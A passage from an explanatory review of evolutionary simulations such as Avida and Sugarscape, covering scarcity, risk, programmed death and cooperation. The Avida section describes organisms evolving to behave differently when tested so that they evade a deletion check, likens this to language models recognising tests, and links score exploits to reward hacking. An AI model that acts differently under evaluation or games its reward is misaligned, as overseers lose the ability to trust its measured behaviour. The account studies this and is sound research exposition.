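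This was a severe test because the researchers had picked the pairs in which the robust strain was at the greatest disadvantage. It does not show what makes a program robust, which Wilke and Adami admit they did not understand well in digital organisms, though redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions seem to contribute. They also wrote in 2003 that virologists had no clear evidence of a slow strain beating a fast one in this way. According to *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), experiments with biochemical organisms have since verified the effect.

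### How many types a limited supply can sustain

In the EQU experiment, rewards never ran out, however many organisms claimed them. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tied each of the nine functions to a resource that organisms could use up. Every resource flowed in at the same constant rate, and the more organisms used one, the less each of them got. The team varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude and ran 25 well-mixed populations of 3,000 organisms at each level.

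Diversity was highest at intermediate resource inflows, where up to six types coexisted. A type that used a neglected resource had little competition for it and spread, but its advantage shrank as it became common. At the lowest inflows, computing a function used more energy than it gained, and the organisms that took over lived on their basic energy supply alone. At the highest inflows, no resource ran short, so rarity brought no benefit, and one fast-copying type that used only the simplest functions dominated.

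Chow and colleagues identified types by their distance on the family tree, which on its own might only have shown that lineages had drifted apart. But the six types in one community also differed in the resources they used. One used a single resource and another used five, and each of the six was the heaviest user of at least one. With mutation switched off, a type introduced in small numbers grew to a stable level alongside the others. Competition for several limited resources was enough to maintain variety in these communities, which had no parasites of the kind that seemed to preserve it in Tierra.

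The experiment is less informative about survival. The population stayed at 3,000 at every inflow because organisms died only when newborns replaced them. A poor environment reduced what an organism could gain by computing, but it did not endanger those that gained little.

### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Avida can also run an organism by itself in a test environment to measure how fast it copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Ofria made survival depend on such a test. Ofria was researching high mutation rates and wanted to study robustness without interference from improvements in speed. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in the test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This should have prevented copying rates from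 rising, but they began to climb after staying level at first.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, so the system left them alone. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

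Selection can produce this behaviour without any organism having a goal or a notion of being tested. Mutations that speed up copying arise by chance. Most work on any input, so they also speed up copying in the test, and the system deletes their carriers. Occasionally one arises in a program that happens to fail on the test's inputs. That organism survives, and in the main population it leaves more offspring than its slower neighbours. After enough rounds, the only fast organisms left are those whose speed does not show in the test. Ofria had unintentionally selected for organisms that behaved differently in the two environments. A short program that only reacts to a number can show the same pattern of behaviour as language models that recognise a test and can state this in their output.

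Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This slowed the rise in copying rates but did not stop it. Some organisms now performed the rewarded functions only some of the time, depending on the inputs. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Only new mutants were tested, so an organism that passed could make exact copies of itself that were never tested. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, during the run, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

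This is a first-hand account, but it doesn't include the number of runs that went this way. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such outcomes are. But this outcome didn't require unusual conditions. Ofria and Wilke note that Avida's test environment runs each organism without neighbours and does not properly reproduce the levels of limited resources. Either difference could have served as a cue in the same way.

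Flaws in an explicit fitness score can have similar effects. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, once scored candidates by how closely their output matched the contents of certain target files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, so the scoring function had nothing to compare and gave full marks to it and all its peers. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, with a score that favoured low forces on the plane and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, but they created a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero.

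In each case, a program calculated the score, and mutation could more easily produce something that exploited an error in the calculation than a good repair or a smooth landing. Lehman and colleagues connect these cases with reward hacking in AI, where a system obtains a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

### How far the results depend on the reward table

The EQU result depends most heavily on the reward table. Rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as one that performs none. Even the easiest function doubles an organism's speed. In the Moran model, a single newcomer that is twice as fast has about a 50% chance of taking over the population, far higher than one with a 10% advantage. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward but not the size of the rewards, so their experiment can't show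 whether EQU would still evolve if each step brought only a small gain, which would often be lost by chance.

In the study of limited resources, the designers fixed the number of possible niches at nine. The reward table did not determine how many types would coexist or how they would divide the resources, and the division differed from run to run. The contest between fast and robust strains depends least on the table, because both populations in a pair had the same rewards and only the mutation rate can account for the systematic difference between them. Ofria's problem with the test environment could arise only if organisms had some way to gain speed, but it did not depend on this particular set of functions.

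In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) also studied a system without a table of tasks. They started with 16,384 programs of random Z80 code, much as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had, but limited the programs' energy. Each program receives 24 units per round and uses one for every instruction it executes. When two programs are paired, the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. Programs can also steal energy from their partners, but a fifth of what they take is lost. Self-copying programs again evolved without any reward for copying, and they seldom stole.

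Useful behaviour can therefore evolve under an energy limit without a designer rewarding each step towards it. The designers' choices still matter, since they set how much energy programs receive, how much each instruction uses and how much is lost in theft. They left out lossless theft because it would only have moved energy from one program to another. They also let programs survive running out of energy. A program with none left stops until the next round's supply arrives, and disappears only if another program overwrites it.

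## What does Sugarscape show about scarcity, death and inheritance?

Sugarscape is a simulated society whose agents gather sugar on a grid and die when they run out. Joshua Epstein, a social scientist, and Robert Axtell, a computer modeller, built it at the Brookings Institution and presented it in 1996 in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Evolution was only one of their interests. More broadly, they wanted to know which simple rules are enough to produce patterns familiar from real societies, such as migration, trade and unequal wealth.

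Sugarscape's agents all follow the same short rules and differ only in a few numbers, whereas organisms in Tierra and Avida have program code that can evolve. But each Sugarscape agent has a private reserve of sugar, which those organisms lack.

### The rules of the basic model

The grid has 50 by 50 cells and wraps around at the edges. Each cell has a fixed capacity of 0 to 4 units of sugar. Cells at the two peaks can hold 4 units, and capacity falls ring by ring around them. In the standard setting, every cell regrows one unit per turn until it is full.

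Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the first experiments, gives the usual starting values. Each agent begins with 5 to 25 units of sugar, a vision of 1 to 6 cells and a metabolism of 1 to 4 units per turn, all drawn at random. Vision and metabolism stay fixed for life, and there is no limit on how much sugar an agent can store. The agents act one at a time in random order, and each does the following:

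1. It looks north, south, east and west as far as its vision reaches.
2. It picks the free cell with the most sugar, or the nearest such cell if several are equally rich.
3. It moves there in a single step and takes all the sugar.
4. It uses up sugar equal to its metabolism, and the simulation deletes it if its store is exhausted.

Suppose an agent with a metabolism of 3, a vision of 1 and a store of 6 units starts in an outer ring, where cells hold 1 unit. The nearest cell with 3 units is six cells to the east, but the agent can see only its immediate neighbours. Each turn it gains 1 unit and uses 3, so it has 4 units after the first turn, 2 after the second and none after the third, when it dies.

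With a vision of 6, the same agent reaches the richer cell on its first turn. It gains 3 and uses 3, so its store stays at 6. From there it sees a full cell on the peak and moves to it, which raises its store to 7. By the third turn other agents have harvested nearby cells, and the best free cell holds only 2, so its store falls to 6. The agent has escaped the outer ring, but it will survive only if it keeps finding about 3 units per turn.

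An agent with a metabolism of 4 can never save sugar, because no cell holds more than 4 units. It breaks even at best, and any turn in which it collects less than 4 units permanently reduces the sugar it was born with. An agent with a metabolism of 1 can live indefinitely on a single cell that regrows one unit per turn.

### How many agents the sugar can sustain

The textbook version starts with 400 agents. The population drops quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at around 250, which is the grid's carrying capacity under these settings. Agents with high metabolism or low vision are the most likely to starve. The survivors will probably live forever, because they have no maximum age.

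Epstein and Axtell found that carrying capacity rises with average vision and falls with average metabolism. If each cell regrows at most one unit of sugar per turn, N cells can feed at most N/m agents with a metabolism of m, so doubling the metabolism halves the maximum population. Better vision doesn't change this maximum, but it lets agents find more of the sugar. When vision is poor, many cells stay full and produce no new sugar while agents starve elsewhere.

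Agents can starve even when sugar grows back quickly if they can't see richer cells. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a teaching guide to another version, suggests raising regrowth to 4 units, so that every cell refills each turn. Agents then settle at the borders between rings. An agent that can't see a richer ring has no reason to move, and it dies if its metabolism exceeds what its own ring provides, even though the cells around it are full. With slower regrowth, depleted cells force agents to keep moving, and more of them find the peaks.

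Epstein and Axtell also added seasons. Sugar regrows slowly in one half of the grid and normally in the other, and the halves swap at regular intervals. Agents with high vision migrate to the productive half. Agents with low vision survive only if their metabolism is low enough for them to wait for the season to change, and those that also have high metabolism are the most likely to die. A large store of sugar or a low metabolism can therefore make up for poor vision, at least for a while.

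Survival is harder with a second resource, spice, because an agent dies when either store runs out. In the Centre's version, the grid sustains about 115 agents without trade and about 130 if neighbours can trade sugar for spice. Trade lets an agent with plenty of one resource avoid dying from lack of the other. When agents could also reproduce, about four in five populations without trade crashed and usually died out soon afterwards, while about four in five with trade recovered. The crash is partly due to the setup, because all the founders start at age zero and so die of old age within the same 40 turns.

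### Unequal wealth without inheritance

To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell gave agents a maximum age, typically between 60 and 100 turns, and replaced each agent that died with a new one. The new agent starts at a random place with random vision, random metabolism and 5 to 25 units of sugar. The dead agent's sugar disappears.

Wealth starts out fairly evenly spread and ends up highly skewed, with many poor agents and a few very rich ones. Income, the sugar an agent gathers in a turn minus its metabolism, is much less skewed. The difference arises because wealth accumulates. An agent with a metabolism of 1 that gathers 3 units every turn saves 2, so after 80 turns it has 160 units more than it was born with. A neighbour that gathers as much but has a metabolism of 3 has saved nothing.

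To become one of the richest, an agent has to forage well, be born near a sugar peak and live a long time. Even then, the rules limit its wealth to 325 units (25 at birth plus at most 3 per turn for 100 turns). No agent cheats, trades or inherits in this version, so the simulation shows that large inequality can arise without any of these. It can't show how much real economic inequality arises in the same way.

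A second textbook chapter, Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, describes the basic model as a form of natural selection because fitter agents are more likely to survive. This is selection only in the "focused" sense from the first section, which Godfrey-Smith calls culling. In the basic model, average vision rises and average metabolism falls as poor foragers die, but no agent passes on its traits. Under the replacement rule, living agents remain better foragers on average than newborns, but each batch of newborns has the same mix of abilities, however long the simulation runs.

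### When agents have children

Another version replaces the random newcomers with children. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, pieced together the mating rule from the book's appendix and main text. Two neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are of fertile age, each has at least as much sugar as it was born with, and a cell next to one of them is empty. Agents become fertile at 12 to 15 turns old. Females stay fertile until 40 to 50, and males until 50 to 60. Each parent gives the child half the amount of sugar that the parent was born with. For both vision and metabolism, the child inherits one parent's value.

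This supplies the heredity that the basic model lacks, and over generations average vision rises and average metabolism falls. Starvation causes only part of the change. Suppose two agents were born with 20 units each, so each gives 10 to every child. An agent that saves 1 unit per turn needs ten turns to replace that, and one that saves 2 needs five. In a fertile period of 30 turns, the second can have about twice as many children, even if neither is close to starving. An agent whose store shrinks every turn never has enough to mate.

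However, selection can only act on trait values that the founders had, because the mating rule has no mutation. A child can combine one parent's sharp vision with the other's low metabolism, but no agent can see seven cells away if no founder could. Once every agent has the best available values, selection on these traits stops because no variation is left.

The direction of the change was also predictable. In *Recreating Sugarscape*, Collingridge objects that neither sharp vision nor a low metabolism has any drawback for an agent, and that far-sighted agents can cross six cells as easily as one. A heritable trait that helps and has no drawback will spread. If each extra cell of vision raised metabolism, for example, the outcome would depend on how scarce sugar was, and the experiment would show more about what scarcity favours.

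### Inherited sugar as a shield against selection

Epstein and Axtell then changed the rules so that when an agent dies, its sugar is divided equally among its living children instead of disappearing. This lets wealth outlast a single lifetime and removes the ceiling of 325 units. The Centre's version has noticeably more rich agents when inheritance is on. Large families spread wealth out again, because each child gets a smaller share.

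Inheritance also weakens selection. Suppose an agent is born with 20 units of sugar and loses 1 every turn. Without an inheritance, it starves at age 20, and it never has a child because its store is below 20 after its first turn. If it inherits 60 units at age 10, it has 65 when it becomes fertile at 15. At 10 units per child, it could have one child per turn for five turns before its store fell too low. Its poor vision or high metabolism would then pass to the next generation, along with any remaining sugar.

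Tyson (1997) writes in *Artificial Societies*, a magazine report on the project, that average vision fell over time once agents could inherit sugar. Epstein told Tyson this happened because "inheriting sugar buffers you against natural selection". The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes a milder effect, in which selection continues but more slowly.

Epstein's explanation fits the milder effect better. A buffer can cancel the advantage of sharp vision, but it can't by itself make poor vision an advantage. Mutation bias can't explain a fall, because each child copies its vision from one of its parents. Average vision would fall if short-sighted agents happened to belong to the richest families and so had more children, or if drift lowered it in one run. Tyson may also have been comparing runs with and without inheritance, in which case vision might only have risen less with inheritance.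 Many runs with a neutral control could show which of these happened.

Wealth passed from parent to child weakens the link between an agent's own abilities and its survival. Epstein and Axtell point out that transfers from the rich to their own children therefore dilute selection, which is the objection some Social Darwinists raise to transfers of wealth to the poor.

### The combat rule

In another version, agents belong to one of two tribes and can kill members of the other for their sugar. An agent can attack a member of the other tribe only if the victim is within its vision and has less sugar than it does. The attacker gains the sugar on the victim's cell plus the victim's store, up to a limit set by the experimenter, and the simulation removes the victim permanently.

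The threat of retaliation rules out some attacks. Suppose an agent with 30 units considers attacking one that has 12, on a cell with 3 more, when an attacker can take at most 10 units from its victim. It would gain 13 and end up with 43. If another member of the victim's tribe is within range of that cell and has more than 43 units, the attacker must choose a different cell, because it would become a target itself.

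In this version, sugar also protects its owner from most attackers, and a rich agent protects poorer members of its tribe nearby. If an attacker can take only 2 units from a victim, it often gains more sugar by moving to a full cell on the peak than by fighting.

Kehoe points out that the combat rule doesn't specify whether the attacker checks for retaliation from its present cell or from the one it would move to, or what it does when no cell is safe. As written, the retaliation check applies even to empty cells. The combat experiments can't show that scarcity selects for aggression, because every agent follows the same rule for attacking and no agent can inherit a greater or lesser tendency to attack.

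### How well the results hold up

Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the experiments, partly because the book leaves out details. It describes the sugar map in words and a picture, so anyone rebuilding the model has to reconstruct the map. The rules don't specify when in a turn agents use up their sugar. Versions of the model also differ on when an agent dies. Kehoe's specification removes an agent when its store reaches zero, while the Runestone textbook removes it only when the store falls below zero. The short-sighted agent in the example above would live one turn longer under the textbook's rule.

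The timing of agents' actions can determine whether the population swings or settles. When Epstein and Axtell let agents reproduce, the population swung widely under some settings. Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, tried many times to reproduce the figure in Epstein and Axtell's book but could not. They then compared two versions of a slightly modified model, both starting with 400 agents on a 50 by 50 grid. In the first, every agent acted once per turn, as in the original. In the second, each agent acted at random moments, at the same average rate. Large swings persisted for 25,000 turns in the first version, but the second settled to a stable population in nearly every run, with large swings for only 4 of 100 random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in a run).

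Lawson and Park conclude that the swings are mainly an artefact of making all agents act in step. Their results support this for their own model, though they had to guess the original's map and starting conditions. Swings can also arise if all founders are the same age, because they then have children and die at about the same times, and the next generation largely repeats the pattern.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the full model and repeated all the experiments in the book. Most gave similar results. They then reran three of the experiments with 20 more random seeds. The seasonal migration appeared every time. The population swings were missing in four of the 20 runs, and disease killed the whole population in two of the 20, an outcome the book doesn't list.

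The results differ most on trade and lending. Epstein and Axtell reported that these raised carrying capacity by 10% to 25%. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found an average rise of about 3%, never more than 5%, and a slight fall with a few seeds. In the Centre's version, trade raised capacity by 13%, from 115 to 130 agents, which is within the book's range but well above Kremer-Herman and Gupta's maximum. Nobody can tell which of the two rebuilt versions is closer to the original without its exact settings.

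The Sugarscape results that have held up best are that agents that need a lot of food and have poor access to it die first, that small differences in saving grow into large differences in wealth, and that inheritance protects agents that are bad at foraging. These results follow most directly from how the model accounts for food. The sizes of the effects, and whether a population is stable, depend much more on how the model is implemented.

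Sugarscape shows little about how agents behave when close to death, because an agent with 2 units of sugar left follows the same movement rule as one with 200. It can't become cautious, ask for help or give up, and it accumulates sugar only because the rules make it collect all the sugar wherever it lands. Later versions replace the movement rule with a language model, which makes such behaviour possible. In the original, scarcity can change which agents are alive and which traits their children have, but not how an agent decides what to do.

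## How does permanent removal at zero resources change which strategies win?

Suppose that, unlike in Sugarscape, agents differ in how much they risk and their copies inherit this trait. Deleting agents at zero resources then affects how much they benefit from taking risks, because an agent that reaches zero misses every later gain.

### The chance of running out

The simplest version of this problem is gambler's ruin. Each turn, after upkeep, an agent's reserve rises by one unit with probability p and otherwise falls by one. Let r be the chance that the reserve ever drops one unit below its present level. The agent may lose that unit at once, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it gains a unit and must then lose two, one after the other, which has a chance of r². So

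r = (1 − p) + p·r²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = (1 − p)/p, and the second applies if p is above one half. An agent with a reserve of k has to lose a unit k times over before it reaches zero, which gives

chance of ruin = ((1 − p)/p)^k

If p is one half or less, every agent runs out eventually, however much it starts with.

With p = 0.6 and a reserve of 10 units, an agent that stakes one unit a turn has a (2/3)^10 chance of ruin, or about 1.7%. Staking two units doubles its expected gain per turn from 0.2 to 0.4 units, but the reserve then covers only five stakes instead of ten, so the chance of ruin rises to (2/3)^5, or about 13%. With stakes of five units, the chance is 44%.

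An agent's risk of running out depends on how many stakes its reserve can cover, so a rich agent can safely take bets that would be reckless for a poor one. An agent that stakes one unit until it has 20, and two units from then on, runs out only about 3% of the time. If it survives, it eventually earns as much per turn as the agent that staked two from the start.

Building up a reserve can also be risky. In a model from *Fatness and fitness*, animals risk meeting predators whenever they look for food. Survival falls much faster when an animal aims for too small a reserve than when it aims for one that is too large, because the risk of starvation rises steeply as the reserve shrinks, while the risk of predation rises only slowly as it grows. An agent that can't work out the best reserve should therefore aim for one that is too large rather than too small.

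A strategy with a higher chance of ruin can still win. Agents that always stake two units run out nearly eight times as often as those that stake one, but 87% of them survive and earn 0.4 units a turn. Averaged over all founders, that is about 0.35 units a turn, compared with 0.20 for agents that stake one. If agents can turn income into copies, those that stake two may spread even though more of them die.

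### When a starving agent should gamble

Small stakes become a disadvantage when the odds are poor and an agent needs a certain amount to survive. Suppose an agent has 5 units, wins each bet with probability p = 0.4, and has to reach 10 units before it hits zero. If it bets 1 unit at a time, every sequence of wins and losses that takes it from 5 to 10 has a mirror image, with wins and losses swapped, that takes it from 5 to 0. The mirror image has five more losses than wins, so it is (0.6/0.4)^5, or about 7.6, times as likely. One-unit bets therefore get the agent to 10 only about 12% of the time, while a single bet of all 5 units does so 40% of the time. With p = 0.6, one-unit bets are better, succeeding about 88% of the time compared with 60% for the single bet.

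The single bet does better at poor odds partly because the agent faces those odds only once. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens published a model that leaves this effect out by comparing two food sources with the same average yield. In the model, as *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes it, a small bird has to reach a minimum reserve by nightfall to survive until morning. Under the energy budget rule, the bird should use the steady source if that would take it above the minimum. Otherwise it should use the variable source, because its only chance of surviving is that this source might yield more than usual.

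Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the mathematics. The bird's reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs more than R to survive, so

chance of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the bird needs 10 units, and the variable source has a standard deviation of 4. If both sources yield 12 on average, the steady one guarantees survival and the variable one gives a 69% chance. If both yield 8, the steady source means certain death and the variable one a 31% chance of survival. But if both yield 20, even the variable source gives a 99.4% chance, so the choice hardly matters. Lim and colleagues conclude that selection enforces the rule only when the expected reserve is close to the threshold.

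The evidence from animals is mixed. Kacelnik and Bateson describe an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, chose between a feeder that always gave four seeds and one that gave either one or seven. The birds preferred the steady feeder at 19°C, but preferred the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy. But in the 59 studies that Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed, animals offered variable amounts of food mostly avoided risk, and their choice depended on their energy budget in only some studies. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found that rats avoided riskier patches when food was easy to reach and were indifferent to the risk when it was not.

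Experiments that contradict the rule tend to involve larger species, which can survive a bad day, so the model's threshold doesn't really apply to them. A simulation that deletes agents at zero fits the threshold assumption better than most animals do, but it may still violate the assumption that food above the threshold has no further value. If agents can use a surplus to make copies of themselves, a gamble may also benefit an agent that is in no danger.

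### Long life against many copies

Like the bold agents in the first section, a type that dies sooner can win if it copies itself fast enough. Suppose type A survives each round with probability 0.9 and leaves 0.3 offspring on average, while type B survives with probability 0.5 and leaves 0.8. With survivors and offspring counted together, A grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and B by a factor of 1.3. If they start in equal numbers, B makes up 69% of the population after ten rounds.

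A lives for ten rounds on average and B for two. A also leaves more offspring over its lifetime, 3 compared with B's 1.6. B still wins because its offspring are born sooner and reproduce sooner.

This holds while the population has room to grow. Once the world is full, the winner depends on how crowding limits numbers. If the simulation deletes agents at random until the rest fit, both types lose the same share and B keeps its advantage. If crowding instead reduces births by the same proportion for both types, A wins. A population of A agents is stable when births fall to a third of their normal rate, because 0.1 births per agent then replace the 10% that die. At that reduced rate, B multiplies by 0.5 + 0.8/3, or about 0.77, and dies out. In this case the type with more offspring per lifetime wins, so avoiding ruin matters much more.

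### When caution evolves

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) tested whether caution evolves when risk does not change the average payoff. Each simulated agent inherits a number x between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It receives a payoff of 1/x with probability x and otherwise gets nothing, so the average payoff is 1 for every x. An agent with x = 1 takes no risk, while one with x = 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of a payoff of 10. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring receive a new random value of x.

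Without selection, x would average 0.5. In populations of 100 agents, it averaged 0.69 over 1,000 runs, so caution had evolved. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference.

The effect comes from the fixed population size. Suppose two agents compete, and one always receives 1 while the other receives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each then fills a share of the next generation equal to its share of the total payoff. The gambler gets two thirds of the places if it wins and none if it loses, so its average share is one third, even though both agents have the same average payoff. A big win raises the total, so each unit won secures a smaller share of the next generation. In a population of thousands, one agent's win barely changes the total.

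The geneticist John Gillespie derived an approximate formula for this disadvantage:

effective fitness = average payoff − variance/N

where N is the population size. A gamble with x = 0.5 has a variance of 1, so it lowers fitness by 1% in a population of 100 but by only 0.01% in one of 10,000. In tests with 50 agents, Hintze and colleagues found that about half the disadvantage given by the formula matched their results.

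Large populations also evolved caution if they consisted of small groups. Hintze and colleagues simulated 128 groups of 128 agents, with agents competing for places only within their group. Caution evolved even when half of the agents changed groups every generation. It weakened when agents gambled many times in their lives, because good and bad luck evened out, but populations of 50 still evolved some caution with ten gambles per life.

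In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) found a weaker effect that didn't depend on population size. In their simulations, cautious agents always received 10, and risk-takers received 5 or 15 with equal probability. Starting from equal numbers, cautious agents took over in 53% to 56% of runs in populations from 10 to 1,000. Kolodny and Stern attribute the disagreement with Hintze's group to small differences between the models.

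Mutation is probably one of these differences. Caution has a smaller advantage in a larger population, but a contest between two types also takes longer to settle, so the advantage has more generations to build up. But Hintze's agents kept mutating, and in a large population new random strategies could arrive faster than such weak selection could remove them.

The rule for choosing parents matters more than population size. When Kolodny and Stern let only the top 10% of agents reproduce, risk-takers nearly always won, because about half of them received 15 and so outranked every cautious agent. When the top 75% reproduced, every cautious agent qualified and cautious agents won. But a strict cutoff doesn't always favour risk. When the top 20% reproduced and the gamble yielded 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, cautious agents won in nearly all runs, because too few risk-takers received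 25 to fill most of the places. A simulation that picks parents by rank, as the market of Pilgrim and colleagues does, can therefore favour risk or caution for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy.

These models also assume that each agent's luck is independent. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, distinguish such independent risks from those that strike many carriers of a variant at once, such as storms. Suppose a variant multiplies by 1.8 with good luck and by 0.4 with bad luck, with equal probability. If each agent has its own luck, a large population grows by 10% a round. If all agents share the same luck, one good round and one bad round together multiply the population by 0.72, whatever its size, which is a loss of about 15% a round.

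In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) found the opposite of what Hintze's group found. They had 1,000 random strategies compete in each of 10,000 simulated environments, and the winners were mostly risk-seeking. Their agents chose between gambles with different average payoffs and sometimes chose the worse one by mistake. Risk-seeking strategies did well because they tracked the difference more precisely and so made fewer mistakes. The model also had no scarcity, so its results provide little evidence about agents that a run of losses can eliminate.

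### Why a built-in lifespan can spread

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Programmed death is favored by natural selection in spatial systems*, found that a gene that kills its owner can spread when food is local, although such a gene should disappear if removal is a disadvantage. In their model, each site on a grid is empty, holds a resource such as grass, or holds both the resource and a consumer. In each step, the resource spreads into a neighbouring empty site with probability g, and a consumer reproduces into a neighbouring site that holds only the resource with probability p. With probability v, a consumer uses up the resource on its site and dies, leaving the site empty, which is removal at zero resources. With probability q, it dies while it still has food, and the resource remains. Offspring inherit p and q with small mutations.

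In a well-mixed population, where position doesn't matter, the strain with the lowest value of (v + q)/p wins. A consumer lives for 1/(v + q) steps on average, so members of this strain have the most chances to reproduce over their lifetimes. Built-in death, q, only shortens life, so it should fall to zero, as it did in a version of the model without space.

On the grid, q rose instead. *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2017) reports that it settled at 0.185 when g and v were both 0.05. A consumer's food would have lasted 20 steps on average, but its built-in lifespan was only about five steps.

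Longer-lived mutants did better at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But they used up the food around them, leaving little for their descendants. Consumers that died early left food for their neighbours, which were mostly relatives.

Werfel and colleagues measured the advantage of built-in death by placing single newcomers in populations without it. Newcomers whose descendants could evolve built-in death took over the population 44 to 1,300 times as often as newcomers identical to the residents, which could succeed only by chance. In the reverse test, which placed newcomers without built-in death in populations that had it, the newcomers never took over in 4.5 million trials.

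The effect disappears if food is plentiful enough or if offspring can settle far from their parents. Distant settlement can also drive the whole population extinct. On a 50 by 50 grid, consumers that could place offspring in any of the eight surrounding sites evolved to breed faster and live longer until they used up all the food. They died out after about 5,800 steps on average. On a 100 by 100 grid, the same consumers evolved built-in death and survived.

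Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, reproduced the main result but argue that death is useful in this model because it lets families move. Consumers can't move by themselves. When one at the edge of a group dies and leaves its resource, the resource can spread to the next site, and the dead consumer's relatives can follow. When Kowald and Kirkwood let consumers move and let the distance evolve, the built-in death rate fell from about 0.13 to 0.02.

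Even the remaining q of 0.02 may not have been an advantage. Because q can't go below zero, mutations near zero tend to raise it, a form of mutation bias. When Kowald and Kirkwood fixed movement at a long distance and lowered the mutation rate, q fell further, as this explanation predicts.

Werfel and colleagues had also tested consumers that could move, though only short distances, and q settled at 0.032. They shrank the mutations towards the end of each run to limit the bias, so built-in death probably still had a small advantage. Both groups' results suggest that this advantage would be weak or absent in a world like Sugarscape, where agents travel to find food.

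The two groups also disagree about whether this is kin selection, the spread of a trait because it helps relatives. Kowald and Kirkwood think it is. In a 2015 preprint of their longer paper, Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam object that kin selection normally concerns relatives of the same generation or the next, while these benefits appear many generations later. The disagreement is mostly about the term, since both groups agree that the food goes to the dead agent's family.

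Kowald and Kirkwood also rejected every other model of programmed ageing they examined, including the idea that shorter lives help a population adapt faster. *Directional selection coupled with kin selection favors the establishment of senescence* disputes that conclusion. In its model, ageing can evolve if the environment keeps favouring change in the same direction on a timescale not much longer than a lifetime.

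### If removal is reversible

The case for caution depends on removal at zero being permanent. In the example with p = 0.6, suppose an agent that runs out can return with a fresh reserve of 10 units. The agent that stakes two units now runs out about 0.15 times on average over an unlimited run. If each failure halts it for 100 turns, it loses about 15 turns of income on average, which it soon makes up because it earns twice as much per turn as the cautious agent.

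An immediate restart can reward agents for running out of resources. An agent with 2 units left gains 8 by running out and starting again with 10, so selection could favour agents that waste the last of their reserve. A designer can prevent this by making the new reserve smaller or lengthening the halt before the restart.

Rescue by other agents falls between these cases. In the Energy Society, a later simulation of language-model agents, a donation can reverse deactivation. Suppose there is a 50% chance, each time an agent runs out, that another agent restores its 10 units. At stakes of two, its chance of permanent removal falls from 13% to about 7%. Staying on good terms with possible donors can then protect an agent as a larger reserve would.

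Hintze and colleagues gave every agent a guaranteed payoff in addition to the result of its gamble, so losing no longer meant leaving no offspring. The larger the guaranteed payoff, the weaker the preference for caution that evolved.

If an agent that runs out of resources restarts with the same traits, running out no longer removes them from the population, and selection acts only through differences in copying. If it restarts with random traits, it resembles the newcomers that replace dead agents in Sugarscape. An agent that keeps its memory could also learn from running out, while one that faces permanent removal has to be cautious before its first failure.

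## Does selection under scarcity favour selfish or cooperative agents?

The agents in the previous section risked only their own reserves. When agents can also feed, rob or mislead one another, an agent's chances of surviving and reproducing depend on its neighbours' inherited traits as well as its own. Selfish variants can spread in such populations even without shortage, though it seems natural to expect shortage to make the populations more selfish. In the simplest models, selfish variants spread whenever agents meet at random and helping lowers the helper's own chances.

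### Why random meetings favour selfish variants

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each inherits a tendency to help its partner or not. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent does better by not helping, whatever its partner does, but two agents that help each other do better than two that don't.

In a well-mixed population, helpers and selfish agents are equally likely to meet a helper, so both receive the same amount of help on average, but only helpers lose anything by giving it. If the recipient gains b = 3, the helper loses c = 1 and half the population helps, selfish agents gain an average of 1.5 per meeting and helpers gain 0.5. Helpers become rarer until none are left and the average gain is 0, although a population of only helpers would have averaged 2.

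Helpers do better if their help goes mostly to other helpers. Let r be the probability that an agent's partner is a copy of itself, and suppose that otherwise the partner is a random member of a population in which a share x are helpers. A helper then meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a selfish agent meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, so helpers receive rb more than selfish agents and pay c. Helping spreads if

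rb > c

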